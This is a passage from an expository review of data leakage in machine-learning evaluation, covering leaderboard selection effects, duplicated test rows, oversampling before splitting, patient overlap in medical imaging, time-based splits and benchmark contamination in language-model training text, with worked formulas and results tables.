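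Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams see their scores on one part of the test data while another part, kept private, decides the winner. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, and according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the private one. Similarity between models is one reason so many submissions do so little harm, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests. Fregonara and colleagues also found in 2026 that rankings largely hold when everyone reuses the same test data. But their experiment gave every architecture the same number of attempts, and a team that makes many more attempts than its rivals gains an advantage. They cite a 2026 study in which a model deliberately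 tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

### Language-model leaderboards

Benchmarks for language models often have only a few hundred tasks, and the leading models score close together, so luck matters more. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much selection inflates the top score on a leaderboard. The method draws a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranks the models again, and records how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. It averages this difference over thousands of samples and scales it to the full number of tasks. Each sampled task includes the results of all the models, so the method accounts for correlated errors.

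On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for the top score of 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimated was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on seven.

To check the method, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But it covers only the models on the leaderboard, so it cannot account for versions that a company tested and never published.

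In 2025, a dispute arose over the testing of unpublished model versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants and published only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

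Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of this practice, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determined the result. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons.

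The two sides were partly measuring different things. The site's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that the simulated variants differed in real quality as well as in luck, and that helping a company find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. Roth tried to make the same distinction between real differences and noise.

In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap is well within the noise, as LMArena replied. But selection leakage arises from this kind of noise. If 27 identical variants had errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would be expected to score about 20 points too high. LMArena's lower figure assumes more votes per variant, which makes each rating more accurate.

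Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that difference may be real, but a company that could submit only one version would have had to choose without knowing how users would vote.

Unlike a fixed test set, the site keeps collecting votes, and the new ones dilute those that raised the chosen model's score by luck. LMArena (2025) changed its policy in May 2025 so that if a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score is labeled "provisional" until it has received 2,000 new votes. If the rating combines these with 3,000 earlier votes, an initial excess of 11 points would fall to about 7. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the excess completely, as would scoring the model on a test set that nobody had used to choose it.

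## Copies of test rows in the training set

Row overlap means that the training set contains exact or near copies of test rows, usually with their labels. This is training on evaluation data in the strictest sense because the fitting algorithm receives test rows, which doesn't happen when an analyst only tunes on test scores. Row overlap mostly happens by accident, as when someone merges two exports of the same database, collects the same photograph from two websites, or duplicates the rare cases in a table before splitting it.

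A copy records the same observation as the original row. Identical rows are not always copies, because different people will often give the same answers in a survey with a few multiple-choice questions. New respondents will often give those answers too, so deleting the repeats would make common cases look rarer than they are. Repeated measurements of one person are separate observations and cause a different problem.

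### What a memorised copy adds to the score

Suppose that a share d of the test rows has a copy in the training set, that the model has memorised the labels of these copies, and that it is right on a share a of all other rows. Its test accuracy is

score = d + (1 − d)a.

Suppose a model has accuracy a = 0.8 on unseen rows and gets every copied row right. Copying 10% of the test rows into the training set raises its measured accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and copying 30% raises it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If d is the share of test rows copied, the inflation is d(1 − a), here 2 and 6 points. This is much smaller than d because the model would have got most of the copied rows right anyway. The inflation is larger for a model that only guesses between two classes, whose accuracy would rise from 0.50 to 0.65 with 30% copied.

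Many models memorise imperfectly. If a share d of the test rows have copies in the training set, and the model's accuracy is m on those rows and a on the rest, its score is dm + (1 − d)a and the inflation is d(m − a). With a = 0.8 and m = 0.85, the score rises by 0.5 percentage points when 10% of the test rows have copies, and by 1.5 points when 30% do.

AUC can rise faster than accuracy, because a memorised row can put every pair it belongs to in the right order. If the model ranks the copied positive cases at the top and the copied negative cases at the bottom, it can only misorder pairs in which neither row has a copy. These make up a share (1 − d)² of all pairs, so a clean AUC of A rises to at most

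1 − (1 − d)²(1 − A).

The leak can close up to 19% of the gap between the clean AUC and 1 when d = 0.1, and up to 51% when d = 0.3.

### Why a deep tree memorises and a linear model usually doesn't

A one-nearest-neighbour model is always right on copied rows, because a row's copy is at distance zero from it. A decision tree grown until every leaf contains a single class is also always right on them, because a test row follows the same path as its copy to a leaf with the right label.

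Averaging weakens the effect of a copied test row. In a random forest, each tree usually trains on rows drawn at random with replacement, so about 63% of the trees train on any given row. In a five-nearest-neighbour model, the copy has only one vote in five.

A linear model has to use the same coefficients for every row. In least squares regression, adding a copy of a test row to the training set divides the model's error on that row by 1 + h, where h depends on the row and averages about the number of features divided by the number of training rows. With 18 features and 1,900 rows, the error shrinks by about 1% on average. But a linear model with at least as many features as rows can fit every training row exactly, and without a penalty on its coefficients it memorises copies as well as a deep tree does.

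### Copied rows in ordinary tables

Roth (2026) copied test rows into the training data at three rates and compared six algorithms. The table shows d_z, which measures how consistent the inflation is across datasets.

| Model | 5% copied | 10% copied | 30% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
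| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The order follows each model's capacity to memorise single rows, which is different from its ability to predict. Naive Bayes treats each feature separately and can barely memorise anything. XGBoost predicts very well, but its default settings restrict memorisation by limiting the depth of the trees and penalising extreme predictions.

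The raw gains are modest. With 10% copied, Roth reports AUC gains of 0.013 to 0.026 for models with a high capacity to memorise. Gains across all memorisation leaks range from 0.001 to 0.073. The gap between the decision tree and logistic regression grows from 0.011 at the lowest rate to 0.064 at the highest. The order of neighbouring models is less certain than the gap between the extremes, because Roth ran naive Bayes and XGBoost on only 989 datasets and the others on about 2,000.

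Sharma (2026) added copies of 20% of the test rows to the training set and measured an average inflation of 1.52 AUC points, or 1.18 points of accuracy. Random forests gained 2.55 AUC points, five-nearest-neighbours 1.35 and logistic regression 0.65. The averages for single datasets ranged from −0.02 to 4.82 points. The formula for AUC explains most of this variation, since it limits the inflation from copying 20% of the test rows to 36% of the gap between the clean AUC and 1.

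| Dataset | Clean AUC | Ceiling (AUC points) | Measured inflation (AUC points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extramarital affairs survey | 0.703 | 10.7 | 3.57 |
| Synthetic, 150 features | 0.735 | 9.5 | 4.82 |
| Synthetic, 20 features | 0.849 | 5.4 | 2.57 |
| Voting survey | 0.957 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.983 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

In every row, the measured inflation, averaged over the three kinds of model, is between about a quarter and a half of the ceiling. On the two remaining datasets, iris and wine, the ceiling is below 0.4 points and the inflation was close to zero. Sharma's average therefore depends heavily on the choice of datasets, and harder tasks would have given a larger average. Across all eight datasets the ceiling averages about 3.6 points, so the inflation for random forests was roughly 70% of the ceiling.

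### Oversampling copies rows without anyone noticing

In many medical tables only a small share of patients has the disease, and a model that minimises its overall error may ignore them. Analysts often respond by oversampling, which adds rows to the rare class until the classes are the same size. Random oversampling repeats existing rows. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates new ones. It takes a row x from the rare class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x′ in the same class, and places a new row somewhere on the line between them:

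x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Oversampling a rare class before splitting the data puts copies of the same row in both the training set and the test set. Suppose a table has 900 healthy and 100 ill patients, and oversampling turns each ill patient into nine identical rows. With five folds, the chance that all nine land in the same fold is about 1 in 390,000, so almost every ill patient's row in a test fold has a copy in the training folds. Half of the rows in the balanced table come from ill patients, so d, the fraction of test rows with a copy in the training set, is about 0.5.

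SMOTE offers little protection against copied rows, even though it generates new ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that, with its default settings, SMOTE tends to copy the original rows as the sample grows. SMOTE places each new row on the line between an original row and one of its nearest neighbours, and that line gets shorter as the neighbours get closer.

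Roth compared the two methods on 777 imbalanced datasets and found leaks of almost the same size, with a d_z of 0.55 for SMOTE and 0.56 for random oversampling. Roth writes in the introduction that the oversampled rows do not cross the split, but in the results section that the oversampling came before it. The size of the effect supports the second description. In a related experiment, oversampling raised AUC by 0.247 on samples of 50 rows and by 0.069 on samples of 2,000. According to Intharah and colleagues, legitimate oversampling raised the average AUC by 0.04 for support vector machines and 0.07 for decision trees in a 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets. If the clean arm did no oversampling, a legitimate benefit could therefore explain much of the gain at 2,000 rows, but not the gain at 50.

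Roth concludes that the leak shrinks with more data because a model with plenty of legitimate rows relies less on the copies. More data does raise *a* in the formula, but it doesn't lower *d*, so the leak can remain large on a big dataset if the task is hard. Roth's figures for 5,000 and 10,000 rows were 0.129 and 0.122, but Roth set them aside because few of the larger datasets were imbalanced enough to include.

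The clearest demonstration uses data with no pattern to learn. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 rows with five random features and labelled a random 10% of the rows positive. A classifier scored an AUC of 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split, and 0.95 when they applied it before.

### Published medical models

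Vandewiele and colleagues ran that simulation to explain why many studies reported near-perfect predictions of preterm birth, although the problem is far from solved in practice. The studies used a public database of electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that 11 of these studies had oversampled before the split and rebuilt them all, filling in missing details as favourably as they could. The table lists six of the seven that reported an AUC. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more rows in regions where the rare class is hard to classify.

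| Model and oversampling method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
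| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

Vandewiele and colleagues could get near the published scores only by oversampling before they split the data. In the corrected versions of all 11 models, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.62. A reviewer called the error quite obvious, and the researchers replied that many studies containing it had still passed peer review in high-profile journals.

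*Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) repeated the comparison on 15 datasets of measurements from medical scans. Oversampling before cross-validation inflated the AUC by up to 0.34. The inflation grew by about 0.10 each time the ratio of the larger to the smaller class rose by one, because a more imbalanced table needs more artificial rows. Undersampling, which removes rows from the larger class, changed the AUC by at most 0.042, as one would expect, since it creates no copies.

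Demircioğlu also cites Vandewiele and colleagues as finding a bias of only 3 to 10%, but that range is the benefit of oversampling correctly compared with not oversampling. The leak inflated AUC by 0.36 to 0.49 in the six models above.

Demircioğlu used the rule of 0.10 per unit of imbalance to estimate the true performance of a published model that detected bone metastases too faint for radiologists to see. The published score was 0.85, and the estimate is 0.65 to 0.70. Another study predicted lung metastases in thyroid cancer, where only 212 of 9,738 patients had them, and reported 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu attributes the difference to leakage. Some of it may be real, because undersampling to equal classes would discard almost all the patients without metastases. These estimates are based on published descriptions, not re-analyses, so they are weaker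 evidence than the rebuilt preterm models.

The error is still common. Intharah and colleagues examined the full text of 110 randomly sampled studies that apply resampling to a practical problem. Of these, 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, 41 had resampled only the training data, and 23 didn't say. After weighting by the number of papers in each period, they estimated that 37% of applications make this mistake (95% interval 26% to 48%), with no clear trend over time. AI systems classified the studies, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Demircioğlu found a lower rate in radiomics, where 5 of 34 papers from 2023 appeared to have made the mistake.

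Oversampling inside each training fold removes the leak, but many analysts could skip oversampling altogether. In tests by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE did not improve the AUC of random forests or gradient boosting compared with no resampling. Adjusting the threshold for calling a case positive, without adding any rows, gave a better balance between false positives and false negatives.

### Near copies in image benchmarks

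Copies are harder to find among photographs, because the same picture can appear on the web with a different crop, colour or size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two widely used benchmarks for image recognition, each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Both are subsets of Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures gathered automatically from search engines.

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the closest. They found copies of 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images in the training sets. Including repeats within the test sets, 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates. Most duplicates were edited versions of the same photograph.

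They replaced these images with new ones from Tiny Images and retested six network designs. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. They describe this in the abstract as a drop in accuracy of 9% to 14%, but those percentages are relative increases in the error rate. The ranking hardly changed. Only two networks swapped places on CIFAR-10, and their original error rates were 3.89% and 3.90%.

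The results for one of the networks, ResNet-110, provide a check on the formula. Its error rate on test images that had a copy in the training set was 0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for CIFAR-100, which is close to full memorisation.

| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a training copy (d) | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| Error on these images | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error on the other images (calculated) | 5.4% | 28.3% |
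| Inflation predicted by d(m − a) | 0.15 points | 2.3 points |
| Measured rise in error after replacement | 0.51 points | 3.19 points |

The measured rise is larger than the formula predicts, especially on CIFAR-10. The totals imply that the network misclassified about 16% of the replacement images in CIFAR-10, three times its error rate on the images that Barz and Denzler left in place. The replacements may have been harder, in which case leakage didn't cause most of the rise on CIFAR-10. The copied images may also have been unusually hard, in which case the formula underestimates the effect of the leak, because it assumes they were typical. Training the same network without the copied images would show how much of the rise came from leakage.

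The number of copies also depends on what counts as one. Recht and colleagues put the share of duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set at 8%, according to Barz and Denzler, whose own figure was less than half that. Counts differ far more when the training set is Tiny Images itself. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes an earlier filter that flagged nearly 14 million pictures there as near duplicates of 10,000 CIFAR test images, though almost none were true duplicates. A stricter search removed 24,000 copies of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images. An overly broad filter throws away useful training data, while one that looks only for identical pixels misses most of the copies that Barz and Denzler found.

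### Duplicate entries in a psychology dataset

Duplicates also occur in small datasets that researchers compile by hand. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 psychology papers to predict whether their findings would replicate, then applied it to more than 14,000 other psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) found 37 duplicates among the 388 entries.

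Removing the duplicates did not lower the score. The original AUC was 0.74. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos got 0.68 when they rebuilt the model with the duplicates and 0.76 with a cleaned dataset. But they tuned the settings and simplified the model at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the duplicates.

Three papers also appeared with conflicting labels, because one replication of each had succeeded and another had failed. A model that memorises one entry will get the other wrong, so such copies can lower a score. Before deleting either copy, researchers must decide which label is right. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos left those papers out.

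## Rows from the same person, place or period on both sides of the split

Rows can be dependent even after every duplicate is deleted from a table. Two scans of one patient, for example, show the same skull and usually have the same diagnosis. Different rows are dependent if they share a person, family, place or period. When dependent rows lie on both sides of the split, a model that learns what they share can get the test row right from the label of the related training row.

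### The same split can be clean or leaky

Suppose a hospital has ten scans of each of 200 patients, and an analyst shuffles the 2,000 scans into five folds. Each test scan then has about seven other scans of the same patient in the training set. This is leakage if the analyst claims that the model can diagnose new patients, because the training set will contain no scans of them. If the hospital instead wants the model to read later scans of the same 200 patients, training on their earlier scans is legitimate, because those scans will be available in real use too.

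Kapoor and Narayanan therefore count dependence between training and test rows as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence. One study in their survey claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested the model on other images from the patients it was trained on. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) recommend that the validation data have the same relationship to the training data as the data in clinical use will have.

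A random split may be unsuitable even when a model is meant for patients already in its training data. Random folds put scans from the same day on both sides and let the model train on scans taken after the test scan. For a model that will be used on the same person on another day, *The NERVE-ML checklist* (2025), a guide for neural engineering, recommends keeping all data from one session on the same side.

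| Claim | Rows to keep together | Random split of rows |
|---|---|---|
| The model can diagnose new patients | All rows of a patient | Leaky |
| The model works for known patients on a later day | All rows of a session, with only earlier sessions in training | Leaky |
| The model can finish labelling a recording that an expert has labelled in part, at random | None | Clean |

### Brain scans cut into slices

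A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head is a three-dimensional image. Researchers often cut it into two-dimensional slices and treat each slice as a row. Neighbouring slices look very similar, and every slice gets the patient's diagnosis as its label.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three neural networks to separate patients from healthy people, splitting the data once by person and once by slice. The table gives the three networks' average accuracy on slices. Half of the people in each dataset were healthy, so guessing would score about 50%.

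| Data | People | Split by person | Split by slice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 67% | 97% | 30 |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68% | 96% | 27 |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 55% | 99% | 44 |
| Early Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48% | 95% | 47 |
| Early Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 49% | 95% | 46 |
| Random labels, OASIS | 200 | 51% | 95% | 44 |

For the last row, they gave each person a random diagnosis, so the scans contained no information about the label. The networks still scored 95% when slices of the same person were on both sides of the split, which they could do only by recognising the person. The results in the two Parkinson's rows are similar, which suggests that those networks had learned nothing useful about the disease either.

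The abstract gives the inflation on the Versilia data as 55 points, but that is the gap for one of the three networks, and the average gap is 46. Yagis and colleagues also note that their networks overfitted badly. Better training might have raised the scores under the split by person and narrowed the gaps.

*3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) reports 99.2% accuracy with a split by slice and 79.2% with a split by person. The second figure is 42 correct out of 53 people, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way.

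### Smaller gaps for brain tumours

The gap is smaller when the task is easier. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used 3,064 slices from 233 people with one of three types of tumour. They compared splitting by slice with splitting by person, using folds with the same sizes and mix of tumours, and found no exact duplicates. Splitting by slice raised balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the three types, by 3.2 to 4.6 points for four networks.

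The networks already scored 92% to 95% when no patient was on both sides of the split, so the leak could add at most 5 to 8 points. It cut their measured error rates by 56% to 70%, compared with about 90% in most rows of the table above. It also made the networks look better calibrated. For one network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.2 points to 0.3.

Li and Oluwadare then tried to measure the effect of the patient alone. They kept the test slices fixed and added to the training set either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices from other people with the same tumour type. Scores were higher with the patients' own slices, by 4.5 and 5.9 points in one fold but only 0.2 and 1.9 points in another, and only one of these four differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one scan also share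 the tumour's position and the scanner settings, so the experiment could not show what the networks had recognised. This uncertainty matters little for a claim about new patients, since the training set will have no other slices from their scans.

Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, studied a popular collection of 7,200 brain images whose curator had announced that its training and test sets no longer overlapped. They found that 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated. They could trace 917 test images to the collection that Li and Oluwadare used, and 915 of these came from patients who also had images in the training set.

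They trained the same models twice on the same images. The looser folds kept together only the copies found in a first, incomplete search, while the stricter folds also kept together mirrored copies and all images of a known patient. Accuracy was generally 3 to 8 points lower with the stricter folds. For networks retrained in full, accuracy dropped by 3.7 to 4.0 points on images that had a copy in the looser training folds, by 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that shared only a patient with those folds, and by close to zero on the rest. For these networks, having a different slice of the same patient in the training data therefore helped about as much as having a copy.

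Duong and colleagues earlier estimated the inflation at below 0.5 points, but they now call that estimate wrong. They had compared test images that had a copy in training with test images that didn't, and the two groups came from different sources.

### Retinal images and the other eye

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image cross-sections of tissue that can be less than 0.02 millimetres apart. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) trained one small network on three OCT collections, one of which exists in two versions.

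| Data | Accuracy, split by person or scan | Accuracy, split by image | Rise in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Srinivasan (45 people) | 60% | 90% | 16.8 |
| Retina, Kermany version 2 (over 5,000 people) | 67% | 77% | 6.3 |
| Retina, Kermany version 3 (over 5,000 people) | 67% | 74% | 3.9 |
| Breast tissue, AIIMS (45 people) | 93% | 98% | 0.4 |

The inflation was smallest for breast tissue, where the clean score was already too high to rise much. Among the retinal collections, it was largest for Srinivasan, which had the fewest people. The Srinivasan images also included rotated and flipped copies, which may explain part of the 30-point gap in accuracy. The second Kermany version came already split, with an overlap of 92% between its training and test sets, and the network scored 91% on that split. Many published studies had used the split as supplied.

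Two eyes of the same person are less alike than two slices of the same eye. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained after a random split of retinal photographs with one trained after a split by patient. It tests both on the same 362 eyes, whose partner eyes were in the first model's training set. The first model's AUC was 1.2 points higher on average over three random splits. On 276 eyes from patients in neither model's training set, the first model's AUC was 0.4 points lower.

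The difference was close to one point or slightly more in all three splits, but it was tested for significance in only one, where it was not significant. The effect is probably so small because one eye's label was often wrong for the other. On average across seven disease categories, 44% of the patients with a disease had it in only one eye.

### Repeated participants, siblings and twins

In 2024 Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated the data of 20% of the participants in their smallest brain-scan dataset. The correlation r rose by 0.04 for age, 0.14 for the reasoning score and 0.28 for attention problems. As with leaky feature selection, the weakest model gained the most. A real second scan would differ from the first, so it would probably inflate r less than a copy does.

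Putting members of one family on both sides of the split left r unchanged for age and reasoning and raised it by 0.02 for attention problems. But 471 of the 605 participants had no relative in the dataset, so Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated the test on 563 pairs of twins from their largest dataset. Splitting twins across folds raised r by 0.04 for age and by 0.02 for both reasoning and attention problems.

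Twins are the same age, so a model that could match a child to its twin would predict age almost perfectly. The small rise suggests that ridge regression on these features can barely match twins. A model that memorises more might gain more. With only 100 children, the change in r for reasoning from splitting families ranged from −0.34 to +0.25.

### Random folds against forward-in-time splits

A model that predicts the future can only learn from the past. Random folds break this rule because a model can train on Monday and Wednesday and then be tested on Tuesday. It can use the days on either side of the test day and learn how the pattern changed afterwards. In a forward-in-time split, the analyst sorts the rows by date, trains on the earliest block and tests on the next. The analyst then adds that test block to the training set and tests on the block after it.

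Comparing the two scores directly would overstate the leak. With 1,000 rows in five blocks, the forward split trains on 200, 400, 600 and 800 rows, or 500 on average. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation always trains on 800 rows, and a model with more training rows usually scores higher even without a leak. Roth (2026) therefore added a control that shuffled the rows but used the same training sizes as the forward split. The control's AUC minus the forward split's AUC is the effect of time alone.

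| Datasets | Number | Mean effect of time (AUC) | Share with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Columns that only sound like dates | 23 | +0.002 | Not reported |

Roth included the currency series as a control because prices in an efficient market have no pattern over time to exploit. The series show that the method does not produce an effect by itself. The third group, with columns such as hours worked per week, is probably the better check, because many of its tables should contain something a model can predict.

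The average of +0.023 is not very reliable. Only eight of the 14 datasets had a positive effect. For one of those eight, on credit card fraud, the effect was +0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but +0.013 on all 284,000. Roth doesn't say which figure went into the average. If it was the larger one, using the smaller one would cut the average to about 0.015. The other effects Roth lists, for electricity prices, a drug directory and road safety, were between 0.02 and 0.03.

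Ordinary cross-validation cannot reveal this leak because it affects every fold. Each test row has rows from the same person, place or period in training, so the scores agree across folds and changing the random seed makes no difference. Roth's main experiments don't measure this leak either, because they compare a leaky and a clean pipeline on the same random folds, and both scores include it.

### Splitting by group or by block

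Grouped cross-validation assigns whole groups to folds instead of single rows. In the hospital example, the analyst would randomly divide the 200 patients into five folds of 40, keeping each patient's ten scans together. If the analyst also tunes settings, the inner folds need the same grouping. Otherwise the search will favour settings that help a model recognise patients.

For measurements from different places, blocked cross-validation divides the map into regions and holds out whole regions for testing. The regions must be wider than the distance over which neighbouring measurements resemble each other, or most test rows will still have close neighbours in training. Roth, Sharma, and Rosenblatt and colleagues did not measure how much spatial leakage inflates scores.

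Both methods require the analyst to know what the groups are. Kapoor and Narayanan note that members of one protein family can end up on both sides of the split, and warn that in many tasks nobody knows all the ways the rows depend on each other. Most public benchmarks have lost their identifier columns, so Roth could test grouping on only one dataset, where the task was to predict clicks on advertisements. Random folds scored 0.01 AUC higher there than folds that kept each advertisement's rows together. Roth expects larger effects in medical and shopping data that still have identifiers.

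### When grouping is too strict

Saeb and colleagues recommended splitting by person for clinical models, but some researchers objected that this can be too pessimistic. Little (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, replied that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved. The review *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease* (2024) summarizes Little's point as being that such splits may not be best for every use.

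Splitting by subject can underestimate performance partly because subjects differ, and when there are few of them, the held-out ones may not resemble the rest. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* (2021) explains this for a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each. It recommends reporting results from both kinds of split because it expects splitting by row to overestimate performance and splitting by subject to underestimate it.

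The true accuracy often doesn't lie between the two scores, although that advice could suggest it does. In the random-label test of Yagis and colleagues, splitting by slice gave 95% accuracy and splitting by person gave 51%, when the true accuracy was 50%. Holding out two minipigs at a time leaves 22 of the 24 for training, so the score should be only slightly too low on average, although a test set of two animals makes each result very noisy.

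Holding out whole people is harder to justify when the model will be used on people whose data it was trained on. Suppose a wristband learns its owner's movements for a week before it starts to give warnings. Holding out whole owners would underestimate its performance by leaving out the benefit of that week. Shuffling the readings would overestimate it, because neighbouring seconds would land on both sides of the split. The right test is to train on each owner's first week and score the model on the weeks that follow.

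## Benchmark questions in the training text of language models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and developers train it on far more text than anyone could check by hand. Benchmark contamination means that this text contains questions or answers from a public test on which the developers later report a score. It is a form of row overlap, but with three differences that affect how much it inflates the score. A question may occur once or hundreds of times, the model may have to write a long answer instead of choosing a label, and training continues on other text after the model has seen the question.

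Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on billions or trillions of tokens (words and parts of words), mostly from the web, to make each next token more probable. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a much smaller dataset, often questions with good answers. Test questions can enter the training data at either stage.

### How test questions get into the text

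Most benchmarks are on the web, often with the answers in plain text, so a program that collects web pages can collect the benchmarks too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) searched a corpus of over 500 billion tokens for copies of the test questions and other texts they planned to insert into it. They removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

Individual questions also spread through encyclopedia articles, quiz sites and forum posts. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, searched 100 billion tokens of educational web text for 44,000 benchmark questions. Most had no significant overlap with the text, and those that did came mainly from three of the seven benchmarks. Long matches usually occurred fewer than ten times. A match doesn't always reveal the answer. One page contained a school question about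 insulating an ice house, word for word and with all four options, but went on to the next question without giving the answer.

Filtering web pages for quality can increase the share of leaked benchmark questions in the training text. Developers often score pages with a small neural network and keep only the best. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaperon* that such filters tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores. If a filter keeps a tenth of the text but all of the leaked questions, their share of the text rises tenfold.

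Fine-tuning sets consist largely of questions and answers, so they resemble benchmarks, and the people who compile them may include test questions by mistake or on purpose. Public code repositories may also hold a benchmark's data files and answer key. Programming benchmarks often use real bugs from open-source projects, whose later versions contain the fixes.

### Clean twins and held-out questions

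The most direct way to measure the inflation is to train the model again without the leaked questions. If the second model has the same size, training schedule and other text, the difference between the two scores is the effect of the leak. Wei and colleagues trained such pairs with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted each test question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The inserted material, which also included book passages and invented biographies, made up at most 0.08% of the tokens and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

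Training a model twice takes a lot of compute, so Bordt and colleagues inserted some benchmark questions into one model's training text and compared its scores on them with its scores on questions they had randomly held out. This works only if the leaked questions don't help the model answer the held-out ones, and benchmarks contain many near duplicates. PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, has two questions about how to close a cabinet. After Bordt and colleagues removed such pairs, a heavily contaminated model that scored over 97% on leaked questions scored 42.2% on held-out questions, against 41.9% for a clean model.

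Wei and colleagues randomly chose which questions to insert into the training text from ELLie, a small test of sentences with omitted words. Models trained without inserted questions scored almost zero, but the contaminated models correctly answered more than half of even the questions that had not been inserted. Many ELLie questions share their first sentence, so the random assignment had put related questions in both the inserted and held-out groups.

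### A hundred copies of a mathematics test

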